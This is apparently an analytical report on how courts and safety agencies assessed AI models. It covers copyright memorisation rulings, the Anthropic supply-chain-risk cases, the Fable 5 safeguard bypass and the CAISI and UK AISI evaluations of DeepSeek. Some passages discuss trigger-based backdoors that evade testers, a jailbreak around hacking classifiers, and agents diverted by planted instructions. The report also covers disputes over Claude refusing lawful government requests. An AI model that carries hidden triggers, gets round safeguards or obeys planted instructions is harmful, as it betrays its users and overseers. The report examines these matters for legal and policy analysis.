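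Wyczik makes a more serious objection in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on a copyright blog. He argues that the judges stretched the concept of reproduction far beyond its purpose by applying it to the mere possibility of reconstructing a work, although the model held no physical copy. In a later case, GEMA's claim against the music generator Suno, the same court compared a model with a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, which also store a work as altered numbers and lose some detail, according to *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), a report in the journalists' union newsletter The Freelance. The comparison answers the point that weights do not look like a lyric, since an MP3 file does not look like a song. It fits less well in another respect, because an MP3 player returns every saved song every time, while a model returns a few of the works it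 was trained on, sometimes with errors and only with a suitable prompt.

### How far the two judgments conflict

The two courts' findings differ partly because the courts examined different models. Stable Diffusion generates pictures and GPT-4 generates text, and one model can memorise nine lyrics while another memorises none of Getty's photographs, whatever the law in either country. The works also matter, because fans copy popular lyrics word for word onto many websites, whereas many of the millions of pictures in a commercial photo library may have appeared in the training data only once.

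The evidence also differed, because GEMA alleged storage and tested for it, while Getty did neither. Nobody in the Getty case was trying to prove that Stable Diffusion stores the works, so the judge's statement that it stores none of them deserves less weight as a general description of the model than its wording suggests. Carlini and colleagues had already recovered about a hundred training pictures from an early version. Their work did not single out Getty's photographs, so it does not show that the judge was wrong about those.

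The standard of proof does not explain the split, because the Munich judges found that the model contained the works even though Germany's standard is stricter.

The remaining disagreement is about law. Both courts accepted much the same account of how the models work, in which training adjusts numbers that govern the output. The London judge did not treat learned patterns as stored works, whereas the Munich judges did if a simple prompt could turn them back into the lyrics. A joint test by British and German experts could establish which lyrics or photographs the models reproduce, how often and after how many attempts, but not whether that amounts to storage.

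Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to settle on a functional rule, under which a language model would count as containing a work only if users could easily extract the text. They find this rule unsatisfying as policy but think it is the most likely result under current law. (Lemley has represented Meta and Stability AI in copyright cases, though he had no clients when the article appeared.) The rule would be close to the Munich court's, and it would make the outcome of a case depend on measurements like those described above. Someone would then have to decide how long the extracted passage must be, how many attempts are allowed and how ordinary the prompt must be.

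The findings also become outdated. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from its German chatbot in April 2025 and introduced GPT-5 in August, both before the Munich judgment. The order forbids copies of the lyrics in models 4 and 4o, the only ones GEMA had tested.

### The same model in London and California

Getty is also suing Stability AI in the United States over the same image generator. It first sued in Delaware in 2023 and moved the case to federal court in northern California in August 2025. After the London judgment, Getty announced that it would use the findings of fact in its American case. Getty most wants to use the finding that Stability trained on its photographs, probably in the United States, for which the London judge saw evidence. Stability would like to use the finding that the weights store no copies.

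A foreign finding can bind an American court only under narrow conditions. The doctrine of *issue preclusion* prevents a party from contesting a point again after losing on it. American courts have applied it to foreign judgments when the foreign procedure was fair. The issue must also be the same, the parties must actually have contested it, the first decision must have depended on it, and the party now bound must have had a full opportunity to argue it.

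Getty would struggle to show that its preferred finding meets the third condition. Stability won the copyright claim, so the outcome did not depend on whether it had trained on Getty's photographs, and a winning party has little reason or chance to appeal against an unfavourable remark in the judgment. Stability's preferred finding was essential to the result, but Stability would struggle to meet the second condition because Getty never argued in London that the weights stored its works, and courts generally do not treat a conceded point as contested. The American issue may also differ from the one decided in London, because the American statute defines copies as objects in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive it "directly or with the aid of a machine or device", a phrase closer to the reasoning in Munich than to that in London.

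A finding that does not bind another court can still influence it, but only to a limited extent. An American judge may find the London court's reasoning useful on a point of law. As proof of a disputed fact, however, a civil judgment usually counts as hearsay, and a jury may never see it. English courts have excluded other courts' findings on similar grounds since *Hollington v Hewthorn* (1943). The evidence behind a finding is easier to reuse. In California, Getty can offer Stability's own statements from the London case against the company, question the same engineers again and commission the same tests. An American judge or jury would then make a new finding from that evidence.

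None of this helps or hinders GEMA, because a case's findings bind only the parties and those closely connected with them, and GEMA had no part in Getty's case. German law is narrower still, since in principle only the court's order becomes binding between the parties, not the individual findings behind it.

A US court has already faced the question about Stable Diffusion in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a lawsuit by visual artists. In August 2024 the judge allowed the artists to pursue their theory that the model contains compressed copies of their works. At that stage, an American judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. The judge made no finding about the weights, so his decision does not conflict with the London judgment.

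### Fifty words of Llama

The results for Llama look harder to reconcile. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta in the same Californian court for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria accepted that even prompts designed to make a model repeat its training data could extract no more than about fifty words from any of the plaintiffs' books. A month earlier, Cooper and colleagues had published an estimate that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42 per cent of a Harry Potter novel.

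Most of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different books. Richard Kadrey was among the claimants, but J. K. Rowling was not. Cooper and colleagues could recover 0.13 per cent of Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, or about 130 words in a book of 100,000. For that book, the courtroom evidence and the academic study are consistent. If Rowling had sued, a competent expert using the newer model would have given the judge very different evidence.

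A limit of fifty words for "Llama" is informative only if the version is given, because Llama is a family of models. On one book, the share that Cooper and colleagues could recover differed almost tenfold between Llama 1 and Llama 3.1. Extra training also matters, since Meta had trained its models further to stop them repeating protected text, and such training can hide memorised passages without erasing them.

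Finally, the two figures measure different things. The expert evidence concerned the longest run of words that a prompt could produce. Cooper and colleagues measured how much of a book a model could reproduce in separate 50-token pieces, each under 40 words, when prompted with a new passage of the real text each time. A model could complete thousands of these pieces without ever producing more than fifty words in a row. But in a later version of the study, Cooper and colleagues generated nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from its opening words.

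Judge Chhabria also used the number differently from the judges in Munich. He was deciding whether the training was *fair use*, an American defence that depends partly on harm to the market for the original, and did not have to decide whether the weights were a copy. He took the fifty words as evidence that readers could not use Llama as a substitute for the authors' books. He ruled for Meta, but stressed that these authors had made the wrong arguments and built too thin a record, so others might win with better evidence. The finding covered only thirteen authors' works, so it does not prove that Llama memorises no books.

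### The appeals and the EU Court of Justice

Getty's appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in London in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Judgments usually follow weeks or months after the hearing. The legal question is whether an "infringing copy" has to contain a copy of the work. If Getty wins, Stability could be liable for importing a model that the judge found stores none of Getty's works. The British legal conclusion would then resemble the German one, but the technical findings would differ as much as before.

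OpenAI's appeal was pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich as of September 2026, according to HLC's case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI*. That court can re-examine facts it has specific reasons to doubt, so OpenAI has more room than Getty to challenge the factual finding. The Regional Court has also ruled against Suno on the same theory. The Freelance describes the Suno decision as a direct contradiction of the London judgment. That is fair as to the law of copying, but the facts differ because the Suno case concerns a third model, trained on music.

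The Munich judges had hoped that the EU Court of Justice would clarify the meaning of reproduction, and in the GEMA judgment they pointed to a Hungarian case already before it, the European Audiovisual Observatory reported. In that case, *Like Company v Google*, a publisher of news sites complains about Google's chatbot Gemini. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he recommends that the judges rule only on chatbots that fetch articles from the web to answer a question, and decline to answer the questions about training because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles.

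The publisher's main example would have been a poor test of memorisation in any case. A user had asked Gemini to summarise an article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the answer gave the exact dimensions of a pool that the article never mentioned. Under the Munich method of comparing the original with the output, such an answer is evidence of invention.

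Szpunar also discussed training for the sake of completeness. He considers it generally permissible under the exception for text and data mining, and he addresses the trained model in a separate passage. But he warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional. The opinion does not bind the Court, whose judges have begun their deliberations. If they follow his advice on admissibility, the legal question that divides the London and Munich courts will have to wait for another case.

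Even if the EU Court answered in full, national courts would still have to establish the facts and decide each dispute. The Court's interpretation of EU law binds every court in the Union that faces the same question. British courts may take its rulings made after the end of 2020 into account but need not follow them. If the Court ruled that recoverable text is a reproduction, judges in Budapest and Munich would have to apply that definition, but would need to determine for each model and each work whether the text can be recovered.

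## Two American courts on whether Anthropic can alter Claude

The copyright judges in London and Munich ruled on different models, but in 2026 two American courts ruled on the same one, Anthropic's Claude. Both had to decide whether the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, could lawfully treat Anthropic as a danger to its computer systems. The government's main memorandum was the same in both cases. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in August, and a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the department in September. Much of the argument concerned whether Anthropic could change or disable Claude after the department had installed it.

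### The dispute

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted the background in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work. Anthropic's terms for that work allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence but banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans, because it thought Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably and existing law did not anticipate surveillance by AI.

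On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept, but it refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets the department shut a supplier out of its systems. He formally did so in early March under two separate statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court. One of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, sends all challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

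The department took its reasons largely from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He argued that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the department would be running a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

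### What Anthropic can reach

A company can quickly change a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but once Anthropic delivers Claude Gov to the department or a contractor, the model runs on systems that Anthropic does not control. Two Anthropic executives told Judge Lin in written declarations that an installed model does not change by itself and that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. Anthropic also cannot see what users type. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

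Anthropic controls the training of the next version of Claude. Nobody can update Claude piece by piece like ordinary software, so the company has to train a new model to replace the old one. The department's staff and the cloud providers test each new model with prompts that imitate real uses before the department approves it.

A new version might not behave as the department wants, for two reasons. Anthropic might openly train it to refuse certain tasks, as it already does with requests for help in making biological or nuclear weapons. Or somebody might hide a behaviour in it that appears only when a prompt contains a certain phrase or date. Researchers have built models with hidden behaviours like this, and a tester who does not know the trigger can easily miss them.

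### The ruling in San Francisco

On 27 August Judge Lin decided the case on the written evidence, without a trial. She wrote that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access", referring to backdoor access to Claude once it is running in a national security system. The government had gradually stopped disputing this. On 17 March Michael stated in a declaration that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he submitted a second declaration that discussed only the risk in model updates. Government lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was not the department's true concern.

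The evidence for this finding came from declarations by Anthropic employees, and no neutral expert inspected the installation. But the department uses these systems and had good reason to rebut the declarations, so its failure to do so makes them fairly reliable.

The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Judge Lin was unpersuaded by the remaining concern, that Anthropic might poison a future version. The department decides when to install a new model, so it had no emergency to justify acting before it heard from the company. It offered no evidence that its tests would miss a planted flaw. Many software suppliers could try to slip something harmful into an update, so the possibility was no reason to single out Anthropic.

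The statute in her case, section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise subvert it. She read it as a law against covert acts such as planted code. Anthropic had argued openly for its contract terms, and she found no articulable basis to suspect it of planning sabotage. She also held that the department had skipped steps the statute requires, denied the company a fair hearing, and punished it for public criticism in violation of the First Amendment.

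### The ruling in Washington

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for its view that Claude posed a risk covered by the law. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

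The 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to deny, disrupt or manipulate its function. The majority held that manipulation needs no bad motive, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's news report *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

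Anthropic had told the court that it has no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot keep using AI systems "trapped in amber". Even if nobody can tamper with an installed copy, it soon becomes outdated, and the department must then get the next one from Anthropic.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the law. She concluded that "manipulate" refers to intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, because the verbs around it include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She thought Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

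Her warning has some force. All the leading AI developers train their models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading any of them could fall within the definition. In a petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that this reading gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Act does require the head of the agency to find that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority applied the second requirement loosely, accepting that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining each contractor's uses of Claude.

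### How both rulings can stand

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or subvert, in secret | Manipulate, even openly and with good intentions |
| Can Anthropic alter an installed copy? | No, and the government does not dispute it | Not decisive, because the department will need newer versions |
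| Can Anthropic shape the next version? | Yes, as other software suppliers can | Yes, and it does so through training |
| Does the risk meet the definition? | No | Yes |

The two courts' findings about the technology are compatible. Anthropic cannot access the installed copy of Claude, but it trains the next version. Under section 3252, neither fact shows that an adversary may commit sabotage. Under the majority's reading of the 2018 Act, the training is enough, because a supplier that teaches a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating its function, and the department may be denied that function. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under section 3252's narrower definition but was not bound to follow them under the 2018 Act's broader one.

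The two courts reached opposite results mainly because the statute before Judge Lin in San Francisco required an adversary. Her court also put more emphasis on the installed version of Claude, and the Washington majority on future versions. The government's original claim about tampering during an operation collapsed in San Francisco, while the Washington majority relied on retraining. But Judge Lin also had the risk from future versions before her. If Congress had used the same definition in both laws, at least one court would probably have had to decide differently.

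Unlike the copyright cases, these two had the same opposing sides, so a finding in San Francisco might in principle have bound the government in Washington. A binding finding on remote access would have made no difference, because the government no longer relied on the point and the majority's reasoning did not depend on it.

### What the standard of review contributed

Neither court tested Claude. Both owed the department deference on national security, but they applied it to different questions. The D.C. Circuit asked whether the Secretary had enough support to find a risk, which is easier to show than that the risk is large or that Claude is likely to fail. The same three judges had refused in April to suspend the designation, contrasting a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial control over the supply of AI during a war, according to the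 Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Judge Lin also reviewed the department's reasoning deferentially and wrote that the designation failed even with maximum deference. A court can defer to an agency's prediction, but here the agency had abandoned its main factual claim. Anthropic's account carried more weight under her procedure because the government did not genuinely dispute it. On the free speech claim, once Anthropic had shown that its criticism was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that criticism.

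### Where the courts did disagree about facts

The courts' sharpest factual disagreement was about the government's motives. Judge Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The D.C. Circuit found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term that officials considered essential, not for advocating AI regulation. The two findings formally concern different designations, and Judge Lin was also ruling on the President's order and on Hegseth's attempt to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. But Hegseth made both designations within days of his public announcement.

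Judge Lin had evidence that is hard to reconcile with the contract explanation. The government told her that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model regardless of the rights the contract gave the department. If that was the fear, signing the contract would not have removed it. Michael also emailed the company on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

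The courts also gave different accounts of two incidents. Judge Lin examined one in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident is weak evidence about Claude Gov, a different version with different restrictions. The D.C. Circuit cited refusals to government users as support for the department's fear.

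An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in the overseas operation. Judge Lin wrote that her record did not show what the executive was worried about, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had assured the department before the designation that the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit saw the episode as a dispute that reasonably unsettled the department. Its record included press reports, which Anthropic had submitted, that the company had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about Claude's role in capturing Venezuela's president in January. A judge with those reports could more easily conclude that the department had reason for doubt.

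### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel, or all the judges of the D.C. Circuit sitting together, to rehear the case, citing the conflict with Judge Lin's ruling as one reason. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026), a Lawfare article, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to different threats. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

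The government appealed an earlier, temporary order that Judge Lin issued in March. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Whatever the Ninth Circuit decides, the department can continue to exclude Claude under the 2018 Act unless the D.C. Circuit's ruling is overturned.

### What a shared technical report could have settled

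Before anyone sued, the department and Anthropic could have asked a neutral laboratory for a joint report. Its engineers could have determined who holds the model file, whether any network connection leads back to Anthropic and who can install a replacement. Those findings would have answered Michael's claim about mid-operation tampering. Judge Lin thought the department had misunderstood the technology and that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if it had received notice.

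The laboratory could also have measured what the department's tests detect. One team would plant hidden behaviours in copies of a model, and another would look for them using the department's usual methods. If the second team found 18 of 20, officials would know that their tests catch most planted changes of that kind, but not how well they would work against a more skilled saboteur. To measure open restrictions, the laboratory could have given Claude Gov and its rivals the same few hundred lawful military tasks and counted the refusals. Katsas had only isolated incidents as evidence. CAISI, the government's AI testing body, already tests models in classified settings and could do this work, but it belongs to the same executive branch as the department.

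Such a report would have given Judge Lin firmer grounds for a finding she made without it. The Washington majority could have accepted the whole report and still ruled for the department, because Anthropic would still train the next version. Engineers cannot say whether "manipulate" covers honest restrictions, or why Hegseth acted. They can establish that a supplier can change a future model, but they cannot predict whether it will use that ability against a customer.

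## Safety agencies on the same released model

Neither American court tested Claude before ruling on it. British and American safety agencies had both tested Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, before the US government forced it off the market in June 2026, three days after its release.

### The order against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released the model in two versions on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), both have the same weights. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software. Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards, chiefly *classifiers*, which are smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request about hacking in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The public therefore got roughly the abilities of Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, while Mythos 5 scored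 far higher.

UK AISI tested the model's hacking ability and the strength of its safeguards before release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past the safeguards. None found a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that unblocks a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic had warned that narrower jailbreaks probably existed.

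Amazon's researchers soon reported a way around the safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export control powers to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working at Anthropic. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department's letter did not explain the security concern in detail, and Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence. The order also covered Mythos 5, although the reported bypass concerned safeguards that Mythos 5 mostly lacked.

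### What the bypass yielded

Officials and Anthropic disagreed about what an attacker could gain from the bypass. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which relies heavily on administration sources, reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If that was right, pre-release testers had missed a serious problem.

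Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account, in which the method got Fable 5 to point out several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model tested, even the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the same demonstration.

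Several outsiders sided with Anthropic. The head of a security company who had seen the research told Fortune (2026) that the work was not geared towards attacks. According to CyberScoop, other experts said that nobody had shown the method gave access to dangerous new abilities.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in its result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. The more important limit is that a task every model can do can't distinguish a strong model from a weak one. Anthropic showed that what Amazon recorded required no special ability, but not that the same method would fail on a harder task that only Mythos 5 can do.

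A better experiment would use harder tasks. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports scores of 38.1 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 57.2 per cent for Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, both with their classifiers switched off. If Fable 5 with the bypass scored about 38, the method would have added nothing to what the public already had, whereas a score near 57 would have supported the officials. Neither the company's account nor the officials' includes such a comparison.

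Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were, in the company's words, "extraordinarily strong". In early December 2026, NIST's list of CAISI news included evaluations of Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, but none of Fable 5. One possible reason is that administration officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. CAISI resumed publishing reports on Chinese models in July. A foreign regulator can therefore read CAISI's findings on those models, but has to rely on Anthropic for CAISI's opinion of Fable 5.

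The opinion would not have settled much even in CAISI's own words, because "extraordinarily strong" compares these safeguards with others and sets no threshold. The old safeguards were in place when the department that houses CAISI ordered the withdrawal. The opinion is compatible with that order, since safeguards can be the best in the industry and still fall short of what ministers or officials want for a model with these abilities.

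### How much risk to accept

Anthropic and the administration would probably have disagreed even if they had accepted the same facts. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so if the government recalled every model with a narrow one, it would halt all new releases. Officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too. Anthropic was willing to tolerate narrow failures as long as it could detect and fix them, and the administration was much less willing, at least for this model.

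A senior official also gave a reason that had little to do with the model, telling Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. This change settled the dispute without either side having to concede what the original bypass had yielded. Pre-release tests, including UK AISI's, evaluated safeguards that Anthropic has since changed.

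CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". His objection has force, because without published criteria the next developer can't know what it must show to be approved.

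Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's draft has five levels, from 0 to 4, and combines four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort an attack needs, and how easily someone could obtain the method. If the first score is zero, the rating is 0. Amazon's method would rate 0 if Anthropic's facts are right and much higher if the officials' are, so with this scale the two sides would at least have known which measurement to make.

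The draft also contains a risk decision, because it compares a jailbreak with the tools already available. Every stronger model that reaches the market therefore raises the baseline. The company's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but it would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. A government that considers today's tools already too dangerous would not accept them as the baseline.

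### DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download

Testers of Fable 5 had different versions and levels of access, but the Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so every agency can test the same file. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted to divert them.

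Lutnick said in the same announcement that the results showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The scores do not include that judgement about risk. A minister in Paris or Seoul could accept all the scores and still reject his conclusion, since the American models are foreign there too.

CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. It ran the weights on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's published scores to check the installation. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months.

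The difference came mainly from the choice of tests. On public questions, V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, scoring 90 per cent against 91 in graduate-level science and 97 against 92 in competition mathematics. On two tests with private questions, it scored 44 against 60 in software engineering and 46 against 63 in abstract reasoning. DeepSeek may have trained its model on material close to the public questions, or those questions may have become too easy to separate good models. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it did not pick tests for DeepSeek's poor results.

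To combine many tests into one number, CAISI used *item response theory*, a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a pupil and each task as an exam question, then estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every task from the pattern of successes and failures. On CAISI's scale, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten:

odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

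CAISI gave V4 Pro an ability score of 800, compared with 999 for Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent. To estimate the lag, CAISI matched V4 Pro with an older American model of about the same ability, GPT-5, and counted the months between their releases. The lag therefore depends partly on when companies released their models. CAISI gave a margin of error of 28 points either way for the ability score but none for the lag.

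In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months. That range covers V4 Pro and a second Chinese model, GLM-5.2, together, and it does not fit V4 Pro well on its own. On 70 short hacking tasks, V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a model has to complete a 32-step attack, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best hacking models even then. The lag on that test must therefore be more than seven months. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such tests.

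| Who measured V4 Pro | On what | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Tests it selected | About 2 months |
| UK AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | Simulated network attack | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | Tests in five subjects | About 8 months |

The five-month and eight-month figures measure different things. Hacking makes up only a fifth of CAISI's figure, which also covers software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and CAISI did not publish a lag for V4 Pro's hacking alone. The agencies also used different methods. UK AISI allowed five attempts per task and did not tune its set-up to the open-weight models, so their scores are probably slightly too low.

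Both agencies published findings on the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, and they agreed. CAISI judged it similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. UK AISI found the same match on its short tasks, which differed from CAISI's. CAISI also compared GLM-5.2's overall abilities with those of other models, and the closest match was GPT-5.2, released six months before GLM-5.2. CAISI's estimate of how far GLM-5.2 lagged therefore differed by two months depending on the subject, so a three-month gap between two agencies is not much of a disagreement.

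In July 2026 the two agencies jointly tested a third Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and published a single finding, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 on the same test, with an error of 0.9. The joint assessment does not explain the change. Kimi K3 ranks above GLM-5.2 with either score, but a regulator applying a limit of 23 would have treated GLM-5.2 differently depending on which report it used.

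### Privacy regulators and the DeepSeek app

Data protection authorities acted against DeepSeek in 2025 without testing how its models perform. They examined the app and the company.

In January 2025 Italy's authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese companies behind the app what personal data they collected and where they stored it. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante considered this answer wholly insufficient and ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

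South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission studied how DeepSeek's app handled data. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February 2025. In April the commission reported that the app had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent, and that it had sent the text of their prompts to Volcano Engine, an affiliate of TikTok's owner ByteDance. Downloads resumed that month, after DeepSeek had stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine and revised its privacy policy.

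In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content. She concluded that DeepSeek was unlawfully transferring German users' data to China, because it had not shown that the data was as well protected there as in the EU.

| Authority | What it examined | Main finding or conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | The models | Behind American models, and easier to misuse or hijack |
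| UK AISI | The models | Hacking ability some months behind closed models |
| Garante (Italy) | The company's answers | No adequate account of how it handled data |
| Personal Information Protection Commission (South Korea) | The app and its data flows | Data sent abroad without consent |
| Berlin commissioner (Germany) | The company's data transfers | No proof of equivalent protection in China |

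The privacy decisions neither support nor contradict CAISI's results, although newspapers could summarise all of them as "DeepSeek is unsafe". A university that downloads V4 Pro and runs it on its own computers sends DeepSeek no prompts, so the three privacy cases are irrelevant to it, but a weakness against planted instructions would matter a great deal. The transfers to China matter more to someone in Berlin who uses the app to draft private letters. CAISI warns that testing DeepSeek's own service might give different results from its tests of the downloaded weights, especially on security and safeguards.

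The three privacy cases also rest on different kinds of evidence. Another authority could check the Korean finding by recording the app's traffic. The Italian and German decisions depended largely on what DeepSeek failed to demonstrate, because European law requires whoever handles personal data to show that they comply. DeepSeek could undermine those two decisions with better evidence, without changing the model.

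### How access shapes a finding

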